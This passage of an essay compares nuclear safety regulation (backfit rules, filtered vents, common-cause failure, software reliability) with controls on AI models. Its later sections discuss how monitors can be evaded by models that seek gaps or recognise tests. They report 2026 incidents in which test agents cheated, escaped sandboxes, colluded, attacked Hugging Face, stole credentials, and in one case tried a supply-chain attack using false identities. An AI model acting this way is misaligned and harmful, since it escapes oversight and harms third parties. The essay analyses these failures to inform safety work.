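Closing the reactors was also expensive. Between 1999 and 2013, the EU pledged €2.85 billion to the three countries, including €1.37 billion for Ignalina. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors said the European Commission had underestimated the task, and recommended another €2.5 billion, according to the association. Every reactor has to be dismantled eventually, so early closure did not cause all of this expense. But a government that closes a reactor because an upgrade would cost too much should also count the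 lost electricity and the earlier dismantling bills.

### The American backfit rule

In the United States, the backfit rule protects owners of licensed reactors against new regulatory demands. Jaczko (2012), in *Chairman Jaczko's Comments*, wrote while heading the NRC that the rule exists largely to spare owners expensive changes to reactors they have already built. The rule does not apply before the NRC issues a licence, so the NRC needs a stronger case to require a fix for a weakness found after licensing than for the same weakness found during design.

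To impose a backfit, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost. But if the NRC finds a change necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, it cannot consider cost. It used this exception in March 2012, when it ordered the owners of 31 Mark I and Mark II reactors to install reliable hardened vents.

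The NRC's staff did not apply the exception to filters. They noted that delaying the release and evacuating people can keep the risk to health very low. The NRC did not consider economic losses when it decided what adequate protection required, so abandoned land counted only as a cost to be weighed against others.

In November 2012 the staff put four options to the commissioners:

1. Keep the March 2012 order, which required vents for use before the core is damaged.
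2. Strengthen those vents so that they also work after core damage, at about $2 million per reactor.
3. Add a filter as well, at about $15 million per reactor.
4. Set a standard for how much radioactive material a plant must retain, and let each owner meet it with sprays, pools of water, filters or a combination.

### What a filter was worth

The staff assumed that each reactor would have an accident in which the vent mattered once in 50,000 years of operation. The 31 reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licences, which implies a chance of about 1.5% that at least one would have such an accident.

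To value the filter's effect on public health, the staff estimated the total radiation dose to everyone within 50 miles, averaged over all years, including the many without an accident. The estimate for each reactor was 10.2 person-rem a year without further changes and 2.0 with a filter (a person-rem is one rem, a unit of dose, received by one person). The NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000, so the reduction of 8.2 was worth $16,400 a year.

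Benefits in later years count for less, and the staff discounted them at 3% a year. Over 25 years, this multiplies the annual benefit by

(1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ 17.6

which gives about $290,000 per reactor. The staff valued the other benefits in much the same way.

| Thousands of dollars per reactor | Stronger vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 |
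| Property outside the plant | 348 | 600 |
| Property at the plant | 268 | 430 |
| **Total benefit** | **777** | **1,339** |
| **Total cost** | **2,027** | **16,127** |

On these figures, the filter returns about 8 cents for every dollar spent and the stronger vent about 38 cents. Accidents would have to be about 12 times as frequent for the filter to pay for itself, and about 2.6 times as frequent for the vent.

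### The argument from uncertainty

The staff recommended the filter anyway, because they did not trust the estimates to be accurate within a factor of ten. If accidents were ten times as frequent as assumed, the stronger vent would bring a net benefit of $5.7 million per reactor, while the filter would still cost $2.7 million more than its benefits were worth. The NRC was also considering whether to double the value of a person-rem to $4,000. With both the higher accident frequency and the higher value, the filter's benefits would barely cover its cost.

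The consequences were at least as uncertain as the frequency. In one of the staff's simulated accidents, the release contaminated 72 square kilometres and caused $850 million of damage outside the plant. In a pessimistic simulation, where the plant's water trapped little of the radioactive material, the economic losses came to $33 billion. At that figure, the avoided losses alone would make a filter worth $11.6 million per reactor. The staff had also left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, although three reactors at Fukushima had just had accidents.

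Other arguments for filters were not expressed in money. The Mark I's containment was likely to fail when it was needed, so defence in depth was unbalanced. A filter would improve the balance, and most other countries with such reactors had installed filters or planned to. *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* (Wright, 2013) quotes the staff's conclusion that the quantified benefits did not exceed the costs, but that qualitative factors such as defence in depth justified filters.

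The uncertainty could also weaken the case for filters. Accidents might be ten times rarer than the staff estimated, and some people in the industry thought filters would cost $30 million to $45 million. Even so, uncertainty about how often accidents happen strengthens the case for protection overall, because a high estimate raises the average much more than a low one reduces it. If the true frequency is equally likely to be a tenth of the staff's figure, the figure itself or ten times it, the average is 3.7 times the staff's figure. That is enough to justify the stronger vent but well short of the 12 times needed to justify the filter. Allowing for worse consequences as well would narrow the gap. The staff's argument was therefore reasonable, but it supported the cheaper vent much more firmly than the filter they recommended.

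### The industry's case and the 2013 vote

The industry favoured the fourth option. Maria Korsnick of the Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, a reactor operator, spoke for it at the NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013). She argued that if nobody cools the molten core, the containment fails and the release bypasses the filter. Operators would have to open the vent six to eight times in the first day. They could not leave it open, because falling pressure would eventually draw air into the containment, where it could form a burnable mixture with the hydrogen.

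Her argument about cooling agrees with the staff's simulations, in which water alone reduced the release slightly more than a vent alone. Her argument shows that a filter is not enough, but it doesn't show that a filter would be useless at a plant with cooling water. Preston Swafford of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs three Mark I reactors, also backed the fourth option. He told the commissioners that his company had not decided whether filters were worthwhile but had reserved space for a filter building.

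In March 2012 one of the commissioners, Kristine Svinicki, had given a simpler reason against requiring filters. As the Union of Concerned Scientists paraphrased it, an American reactor would never need a filter because too much would have to go wrong first. The group replied that Svinicki had voted for hardened vents, and that the chain of failures leading to venting is equally long with or without a filter. This was not quite fair at the time, because the vents ordered that month were for use before core damage, when the gas contains little radioactive material. A filter would become important only after a further failure. The reply was stronger a year later, when the commissioners ordered vents that would work after the core was damaged.

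On 19 March 2013, the commissioners decided that the vents at all 31 reactors would have to withstand the pressure, heat and radiation from a damaged core, and that workers must be able to operate them safely in those conditions. They did not order filters. They told the staff to study filtering further and write a rule by March 2017, considering both external filters and better use of existing equipment.

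Published accounts of the vote differ, possibly because they refer to different parts of the decision. Wald (2013), in *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*, reported a 3 to 2 vote for the vent improvements without a filter requirement. *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports a 4 to 1 vote against ordering filters. In its account, only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the order, while William Ostendorff, William Magwood and George Apostolakis preferred to pursue filtering through a rule and Svinicki opposed the order.

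Macfarlane said her visit to Fukushima had influenced her, and described travelling through "deserted villages, full of abandoned homes". The staff had put a price on such losses, but if an accident happens once in 50,000 years, even a very large loss averages out to a small annual sum.

### How the rulemaking ended

By June 2015 the staff no longer wanted to require filters, as Satorius (2015) told the commissioners in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*. They had based their 2012 recommendation on a general estimate of how often cores are damaged. They had since modelled the individual steps by which a long power failure leads to core damage, including the use of portable equipment and the chance of operator error, and arrived at a lower frequency.

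To comply with the 2013 order, owners were also planning to add water from outside the reactor building if the core was damaged. The new analysis showed that this would prevent molten fuel from breaching the containment wall in a wide range of accidents. The staff proposed regulations that would require the stronger vents and the water supply but not filters.

They also measured filters against the NRC's safety goals, which limit the extra risk of death that a plant may impose on people living nearby. None of the simulated accidents caused early deaths from radiation, and the risk of a fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the limit. The risk stayed within the goals even if people sheltered in place instead of evacuating. A filter could not substantially reduce a risk already so far below the limit, so it failed the first part of the backfit test, which comes before cost is considered. In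 2012 senior managers had used their own judgement to pass the proposal on that part.

The newer analysis was more thorough, but it relied on each resident's risk of dying from radiation, a measure that leaves out much of what happened at Fukushima. That risk can stay low even when a region becomes uninhabitable, because everyone leaves. Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce the area of land lost and the number of people displaced. He noted that most other countries required filters because they would reduce the impact of a severe accident, apparently without asking whether such an accident was likely enough to justify them. The staff had also excluded sabotage and terrorism from the analysis, so its low estimate of accident frequency covered only accidental failures.

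In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against seeking public comment on a filter requirement, with Jeff Baran dissenting, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015). The vote ended the attempt to require filters. The 2013 order remained in force, so American plants got vents that could operate after core damage, but owners could leave the vents unfiltered.

### Running for less time or at lower power

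A regulator can also let a flawed reactor run under tighter limits. Ignalina ran for several more years after WENRA decided that it could never match Western plants. WENRA advised the plant to concentrate during that period on preventing accidents and on safe daily operation, since it would be poor at containing an accident.

Setting a closing date for a reactor lowers the total risk by limiting the years in which an accident can happen, but it doesn't make any of those years safer and can make them more dangerous. WENRA expected no further significant improvements at Kozloduy 1 and 2 because they were about to close. At Ignalina, it worried that a plant due to close would struggle to keep enough specialists and keep them motivated.

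The American formula shows why owners of such plants stop investing. It multiplies an improvement's annual benefit by 17.6 if the plant has 25 years left to run, but by only 4.6 if it has five, so the same improvement is then worth about a quarter as much. Each decision to save money may be sensible if the plant closes on time. But if the owner later gets an extension, the reactor keeps running without improvements that the longer operating life would have justified.

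Extensions are common enough to be a concern. Bulgaria and Slovakia missed their first closure dates by four to eight years, and the owner of Kursk 4 in Russia now wants five more years. The closure dates agreed for EU membership held, probably because breaking them would have had consequences beyond the power plant. A regulator who accepts a reactor "for now" needs similar leverage to enforce its closure, or should judge the reactor as if it will keep running.

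A limit on power takes effect at once and does not depend on a promise about the future. The World Nuclear Association lists each Ignalina unit at 1,185 megawatts of electricity, about 9% below the original 1,300. Canada's regulator considered similar limits for the country's CANDU reactors. Running at lower power helps most when a core's power can rise quickly, because it gives the shutdown system more time. It helps much less with a weak enclosure, because a core at 91% power still contains nearly as much radioactive material. It also requires a reliable estimate of how the core behaves at the lower power, which AECL lacked for MAPLE.

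### Which tests accepted an unrepaired core

The clearest European case is Cernavoda 1 in Romania, a CANDU reactor whose core still had its positive void coefficient. WENRA's main concern was the owner's finances, and the EU did not require the reactor to close. Ignalina's core had been extensively repaired, but WENRA ruled that the plant still could not reach the Western level of safety because of its confinement. WENRA was therefore willing to accept a flawed core with strong controls around it, but not a largely repaired core without an adequate last barrier.

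The EU applied its test of reasonable cost to whole designs, so repairs to an individual reactor had little effect on the outcome. The test led to the closure of Bohunice V1, where the core had never been the main problem.

The American backfit rule is the most lenient of these tests towards existing plants. It can allow a flaw anywhere in a licensed reactor, including the core, to go unrepaired as long as the NRC considers the public adequately protected and the repair would cost more than it is calculated to save.

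The strictest requirements for the core, such as the German and American rules on its inherent feedback, apply before a regulator licenses the reactor, when a designer can still change the core fairly cheaply. Once a reactor was running, its owner had money and electricity at stake, and regulators mostly asked whether the equipment around the core was good enough.

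## How much protection a layer adds, and what changes when the core can look for gaps

Whether the equipment around a core is good enough depends largely on how often an accident would get past it. Safety analysts estimate this with a short formula:

frequency of release = (frequency of core damage × chance that the barrier then fails) + frequency of accidents that bypass the barrier

Suppose a reactor has an accident that damages its core once in 10,000 years, and its building fails in one of every ten such accidents. Radioactive material then escapes through the building once in 100,000 years. Suppose also that once in 200,000 years, a pipe leading out of the building breaks outside the wall and releases radioactive steam directly into the open air. Together, the two routes release radioactive material about once in 67,000 years.

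Even a perfect building would lower that only to one in 200,000 years, because it does nothing about the broken pipe. To lower it further, the owner would have to work on the pipe. When NRC analysts considered improvements for the Zion plant in Illinois, they listed measures against this kind of pipe break separately from hydrogen control and venting.

The formula uses the barrier's chance of failing once the core is already damaged, which can be far higher than you would expect from its everyday record. The event that damages the core may also disable equipment that protects the barrier, as happened at Fukushima. In the earlier Mark I study, this chance was about 75%. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, uses this conditional probability to judge how much risk a plant adds by testing its containment for leaks less often.

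The formula also treats all releases alike. The NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* counts only releases that could cause early deaths. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, a French-designed reactor, calculates the contents, size and timing of a release.

### Layers that fail together

Take two shutdown systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands, which is roughly the limit Canada sets for each system in a CANDU. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But a fire, a flood or a shared design error could disable both. If *p* is the chance that one system fails and *c* is the share of its failures that also disable the other, then

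chance that both fail = *c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)²

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *c* at 5%, the probability is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the figure for independent systems. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which covers shared failures.

| Share of failures that disable both systems | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
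| 10% | 101 |

Engineers call this the beta model. Its beta is unrelated to the β used for delayed neutrons. The model is also used outside the nuclear industry, where IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, applies it to simple pairs of devices.

If even one in 1,000 of a system's failures also disables the other system, the risk that both fail doubles. An operating record is unlikely to reveal so small a share, because a system that fails once in 1,000 demands would produce about one shared failure in a million demands. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that the systems have little in common, as the Canadians did when they paired falling rods with an injected liquid.

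A third system of the same kind lowers the joint figure only from 51 per million to 50 if the shared cause disables all three. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), likewise tells owners in a 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* that common-cause failure limits a system's reliability, however many duplicate parts it has. The draft says they need differences in design and physical separation to support a claim of high reliability.

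Analysts can easily miss a shared cause of failure. A later NRC study of five American plants reported that years of analysis and operation had uncovered common causes and dependencies between systems that the Reactor Safety Study had recognised less well. That experience also revealed new ways to recover during an accident, so not every correction made the plants look less safe.

### What a clean test record can support

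Engineers can use testing to support a figure such as one failure in 1,000 demands. A system that failed that often would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 tests in a row. After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

Stronger claims take far more testing. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, states that each test of the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant took about five minutes. The table uses that time and assumes the tests run one after another.

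| Claimed failure rate | Confidence | Tests without failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 46 million | About 440 years |

These figures depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that the tests must present each situation as often as it occurs in real use, and that whatever judges the results must never make a mistake. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, adds that every test must start with the system in the same state. If a test reveals a failure, engineers must correct the system and test the new version.

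Computers are much faster than they were in the 1990s, so engineers can simulate many more tests. Littlewood and Strigini welcome this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct.

Bishop and colleagues put a number on such doubts. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and can say nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, the system always fails if the engineer is wrong. If *x* is the doubt and *y* the claimed failure rate, the chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

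*x* + *y* − *xy*

In this example, the worst case is about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed rate. If the engineer were instead 99% sure of a rate of one failure in 100,000, the worst case would still be about 1%, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the engineer is wrong.

For reactor software this worst case is far-fetched, since a system that always failed would not pass even one realistic test. Bishop and colleagues accept that a long period of running without failure makes the calculation less severe. The worst case is harder to dismiss for an AI model that can recognise tests, because it could pass every test and still behave badly in use.

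### Sizewell B's software and its backup

In the early 1990s British regulators had to decide how far to trust the software at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. The plant has two systems that can shut the reactor down and start its emergency equipment. The primary system runs on computers and protects against every fault the designers planned for. The secondary system, which uses no computers, would cover "the less unlikely faults", a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989), so the software had no such backup for the rarest planned faults. Each system has four channels of instruments, any two of which can trigger it (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*).

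The original plan required the software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the software under this less strict requirement, based on the quality of its production and a detailed analysis of its code. Extensive testing after the plant was licensed supported the same figure.

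The secondary system's figure was one failure in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 10 million. At five minutes per test, this is too rare to confirm directly, so the figure depends on the two systems failing independently. For it to hold even roughly, no more than about one in 1,000 of the secondary system's failures could share a cause with a software failure. The justification for the plant therefore relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. Daly and Orme (1992) reported in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* that common-cause failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability that engineers claimed for the two systems.

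ONR now applies similar limits generally. Its inspectors normally assume that a computer-based system fails about three times in ten demands unless the owner can justify a better figure. For a single computer-based safety system, an owner can claim at best one failure in 10,000 demands, although ONR accepts that better software methods could change this limit. If a plant needs more protection, ONR expects a simple backup that does not use computers.

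A second, separately written program would normally not be enough. A faulty program fails whenever it receives the inputs that trigger its fault, and both programs may receive the same unusual inputs from the reactor. Littlewood and his study group called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if the claims assumed that different programs fail completely independently. In 2023 ONR still called how to demonstrate such independence an "open question". The problem extends beyond nuclear plants. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes and found no preferred way to protect against such failures.

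ONR can accept two computer-based systems as a special case, after extra scrutiny, but hardware backups remain common in new designs. ONR saw strong potential in the hard-wired system of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, and it found that a hardware-based secondary system made the layers of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, different enough from each other. Some requirements have become harder to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of the proposed UK EPR had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

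ONR is also wary of safety cases that rely on combining many modestly reliable computer-based systems. If four systems each fail three times in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will fail together less than once in 100 demands. But ONR would normally allow a combined claim of no better than one failure in ten, because it is hard to know what faults the systems share. An AI developer who relies on several imperfect filters and monitors faces the same objection, especially if similar models run them.

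### When the core can look for the gap

The release formula also roughly applies to AI. Harm occurs when a model attempts something harmful and the controls fail to stop it, or when the harm bypasses the controls. For example, even a perfect sandbox does nothing about faulty code that a developer copies out and runs elsewhere. A sandbox has to let some output through because its owner wants to use what the model produces, much as a reactor building needs pipes so that its owner can use what the core produces.

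The reactor numbers are harder to apply to AI. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Buck Shlegeris, who designs controls for models that may be trying to defeat them, writes that safety engineering is probably the most methodical field at showing that a system is very unlikely to fail. But he does not think it is the best guide for AI, partly because it "mostly isn't adversarial". Unlike a reactor, a capable model might search for a way to defeat its barriers.

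A monitor might check 1,000 equally common kinds of action, always catching 999 of them when they are harmful and always missing the last. In tests that choose harmful actions at random, it would miss one in 1,000, and a model that misbehaves at random would get past it equally often. But a model that knows which kind the monitor misses would get past it every time. The measured failure rate is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know how well the model can find the gap.

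Reactors can face unusual demands too, because people trying to finish a task can push a plant towards a weak point, as the operators did at Chernobyl. But the reactor itself had no tendency to find the state in which its rods worked worst. If a model does tend to find the states in which its controls work worst, the rarity of a gap no longer makes the risk small.

### Reasons a model might still fail

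One reply is that present models have limited ability to act undetected. To use a gap, a model has to find it and have good reason to think that using it will work, often without a chance to test it. The developer decides what the model can access and can watch it constantly. Shlegeris points out that a model, unlike an employee who can go home and plan out of sight, cannot take actions its developer doesn't know about. This assumes that the records of the model's actions are complete and that somebody understands them. Models of GPT-6 Astra's class can already evade some monitors when testers tell them to, but the incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how models behave without such instructions.

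This reply also depends on which model is inside the sandbox. A sandbox's failure rate holds only for a particular model, so a developer who replaces the model has to estimate the rate again.

Detecting one attempt can end the danger, which is another reason for confidence. Suppose the controls catch 90% of attempts and the rest succeed unnoticed. A model that can keep trying has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If the developer stops the model for good the first time it is caught, that chance falls to 10%, because the model must succeed on its first try. If the harm requires three separate steps, each with the same risk of detection, the chance falls to one in 1,000.

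The last figure assumes that the steps are independent. If one gap works for all three, a model that has found it may still have a 10% chance of completing them. As with two shutdown systems, multiplying small probabilities can be badly misleading if the failures share a cause.

The developer must also be able and willing to stop the model. This means recognising the attempt as more than an ordinary mistake, stopping every copy, and accepting the loss of the model's work. False alarms make this harder. If a model takes a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff face 100 false alarms daily. They cannot stop the model each time, and they may begin to dismiss real warnings.

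The threat of being stopped may also deter the model, if the developer would really carry it out. Shlegeris compares such a model to a disloyal employee, who has more to lose from being caught than an anonymous outsider does. Deterrence is plausible for a model that plans ahead and wants to keep its access. It is less convincing for a model that exceeds its limits just to finish its current task, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's test, because such a model may not consider what happens afterwards.

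Developers can also test a model thousands of times, starting each trial from an identical copy, whereas a utility can't repeatedly melt a reactor core to test the containment building. Having identical copies makes it easy to meet ONR's condition about the starting state. Shlegeris suggests that developers might also train a model to carry out a particular harmful task and measure how well it does, which could put an upper limit on its chance of success.

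Such trials address part of the objection because they include a search for gaps as well as ordinary demands. If 3,000 serious attempts fail, the developer has good evidence about attempts of that kind, but not about a model that searches better than the testers did. The evidence also holds only if the model tried its best and did not behave differently because it recognised the test. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests are misleading, the worst case in Bishop's formula is again at least 1%, however many trials the model has passed.

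The results may not apply to the next model either. Littlewood and his group warned that even a long failure-free record is only weak evidence about a new system, because the new system will have its own features and its makers may have changed how they work.

### Copies that share the same fault

A company can reduce the danger from a disloyal employee by having a randomly chosen colleague review important work, because most colleagues are probably honest. Shlegeris argues that this fails when the worker and the reviewer are copies of one model, since every copy could have the same hidden aim.

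In the formula for two layers, this makes *c*, the share of common failures, close to 100%. Two copies that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together almost once in 1,000, so the second would add almost no protection. A different model would be a better reviewer, but its developers would need evidence of how often the two make the same mistakes, beyond the fact that they have different names or makers.

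The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B suggests using something simpler for the last layer. In 1998, Littlewood's group advised against using neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, where high integrity was required, because people could not readily validate the networks' recommendations. A monitor that is a language model has the same weakness. The closest AI counterpart to the hard-wired backup is a limit that does not depend on any model's judgement, such as not giving the AI an account that the task does not need. People can still configure such a limit wrongly, but they can inspect it more easily than they can inspect a model.

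### How nuclear plants plan for attackers

Nuclear regulators already plan for attackers who look for gaps, but largely outside accident calculations such as the NRC's analysis of filters. American security rules, which Shlegeris quotes, require plants to withstand well-trained attackers who may enter in several groups at different points and may have help from an insider who can disable alarms. Plants must also be ready for vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

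Inspectors then test the defences against these attackers. They first work through attack scenarios on a model of the site to find weaknesses. A mock attacking force uses these findings to try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the core, while the plant's guards try to stop it. The exercise shows whether the defences held against a particular kind of opponent, but it does not produce a failure rate that an analyst could multiply by the frequency of pipe breaks.

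Shlegeris doubts that physical security has a general method that AI developers could adopt. He thinks protecting computer systems against insiders is a closer comparison, but says that field also relies mostly on checklists, common sense and some mock attacks. Airports and coastguards have gone further by using game theory to plan patrols against an opponent who responds to them. They can do this because they know fairly well what their patrols can detect and where. AI developers know less about what a model might be able to do or how it might do it.

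Even without a general method, developers could copy the practice of defining the opponent in advance. They would specify how capable a model their controls must withstand, what access it has and how much it knows about the controls, then have testers attack the controls under those assumptions. If a new model exceeded that description, the earlier test results would no longer justify giving it the same access.

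## Where controls around AI models failed and held in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all reported that agents had made unplanned attacks on real companies or people during tests of hacking ability between January and July 2026. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters had not covered part of its traffic for eleven months.

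All three organisations had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the hacking tests. They wanted to measure the most a model could do, and filters that block hacking would have hidden it. Nuclear plants also sometimes disable safeguards for tests. The crew at Chernobyl, for example, had disconnected the emergency core cooling for its test. When a test removes some layers of protection, safety depends more on the layers that remain.

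### OpenAI: a way out through a shared service

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access. But they sometimes needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach a package store, a program on OpenAI's network that keeps copies of public software. The store could reach the internet to fetch new copies.

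The store was a possible bypass, like a steam pipe that runs through the wall of a reactor building. It was also a shared weakness, because many sandboxes used it with the same credentials. If one agent found a flaw in it, the others could get out the same way.

In its technical report, OpenAI traced the problem back to May, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note in the store asking for a file that its task required and that it could not reach. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the store turned into a message board. By 26 May agents were also using the store to reach the internet. OpenAI then missed or misjudged several signs:

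- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the store, staff found that agents had gained an administrator's control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the routes they knew about.

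Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that had been trained while the first board existed.

The July repair failed because OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found in the store but kept a shared service with internet access inside the sandbox wall. Soviet officials made a similar mistake after the 1975 accident at Leningrad 1, when they blamed a fuel tube and left the reactor's dangerous characteristics in place. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Knowledge of the RBMK's faulty rods had also not reached the people who needed it.

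Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, might hold solutions to their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, conducted the investigation jointly. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

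They gained nothing by it. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating, but they had read that the scoring would also check how they found those answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' last recorded action there to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

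OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because the agents were by then attacking its network. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a group of research computers. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. It told the public the next day.

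A CANDU reactor's rods drop automatically, but at OpenAI staff had to decide whether to stop the test. On 27 June the on-call staff had roughly the right diagnosis and still let the test continue, so a better detector would not have been enough.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched the models' training records for the origins of this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns.

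The first was cheating. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for completed tasks, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. One agent had to recreate a program by comparing its own version's output with the output of a hidden original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed the computers they ran on, especially when the tools they were meant to use did not work.

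Agents also rarely gave up. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

The habit of sending messages probably came from training too. OpenAI teaches its models to share work through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. During the training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

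Finally, agents adopted each other's goals. One paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Training had therefore given the model some restraint, but not enough to rely on.

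OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI had trained its models to persist and cooperate because that makes them useful. This training contributed to the danger, just as making the RBMK's core more productive contributed to its large void coefficient.

### Repairs to the model and to its surroundings

OpenAI announced changes to both the model and the controls.

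| Problem | Change to the model | Change to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating and probing | Training also scores how the model did a task | Monitors read the model's written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools |
| Tasks with no solution | Rewards for stopping safely or asking for clarification | Staff can end a test when a monitor raises an alarm |
| Agents working together without permission | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | More isolated sandboxes, without the shared store |
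| Routes to the internet | Training to stay within its permissions even after finding credentials | Two separate layers of network isolation |
| Slow response | None | Clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it |

The monitoring requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents that work at machine speed. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for severe cases, including when staff do not answer an alarm, which would bring its response closer to a reactor's fast shutdown.

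The two layers of network isolation follow the same reasoning as the two shutdown systems in a CANDU reactor. One operates at the sandbox and the other in the wider computer network, so a flaw in one should not open both. How independent they are depends on what they share, such as an administrator's account or a piece of software. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack these boundaries regularly, which should help find such links.

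The repairs slowed OpenAI's model development. OpenAI paused an important stage of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Astra's perfect result in OpenAI's later test of authorised scope is encouraging evidence that the changes to the model worked, though Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

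### AISI: an outdated assumption

AISI's incident happened in the same month, but no agent tried to get out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and the test would resemble the work of a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

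Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the exercise, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier contribution to make it look harmless.

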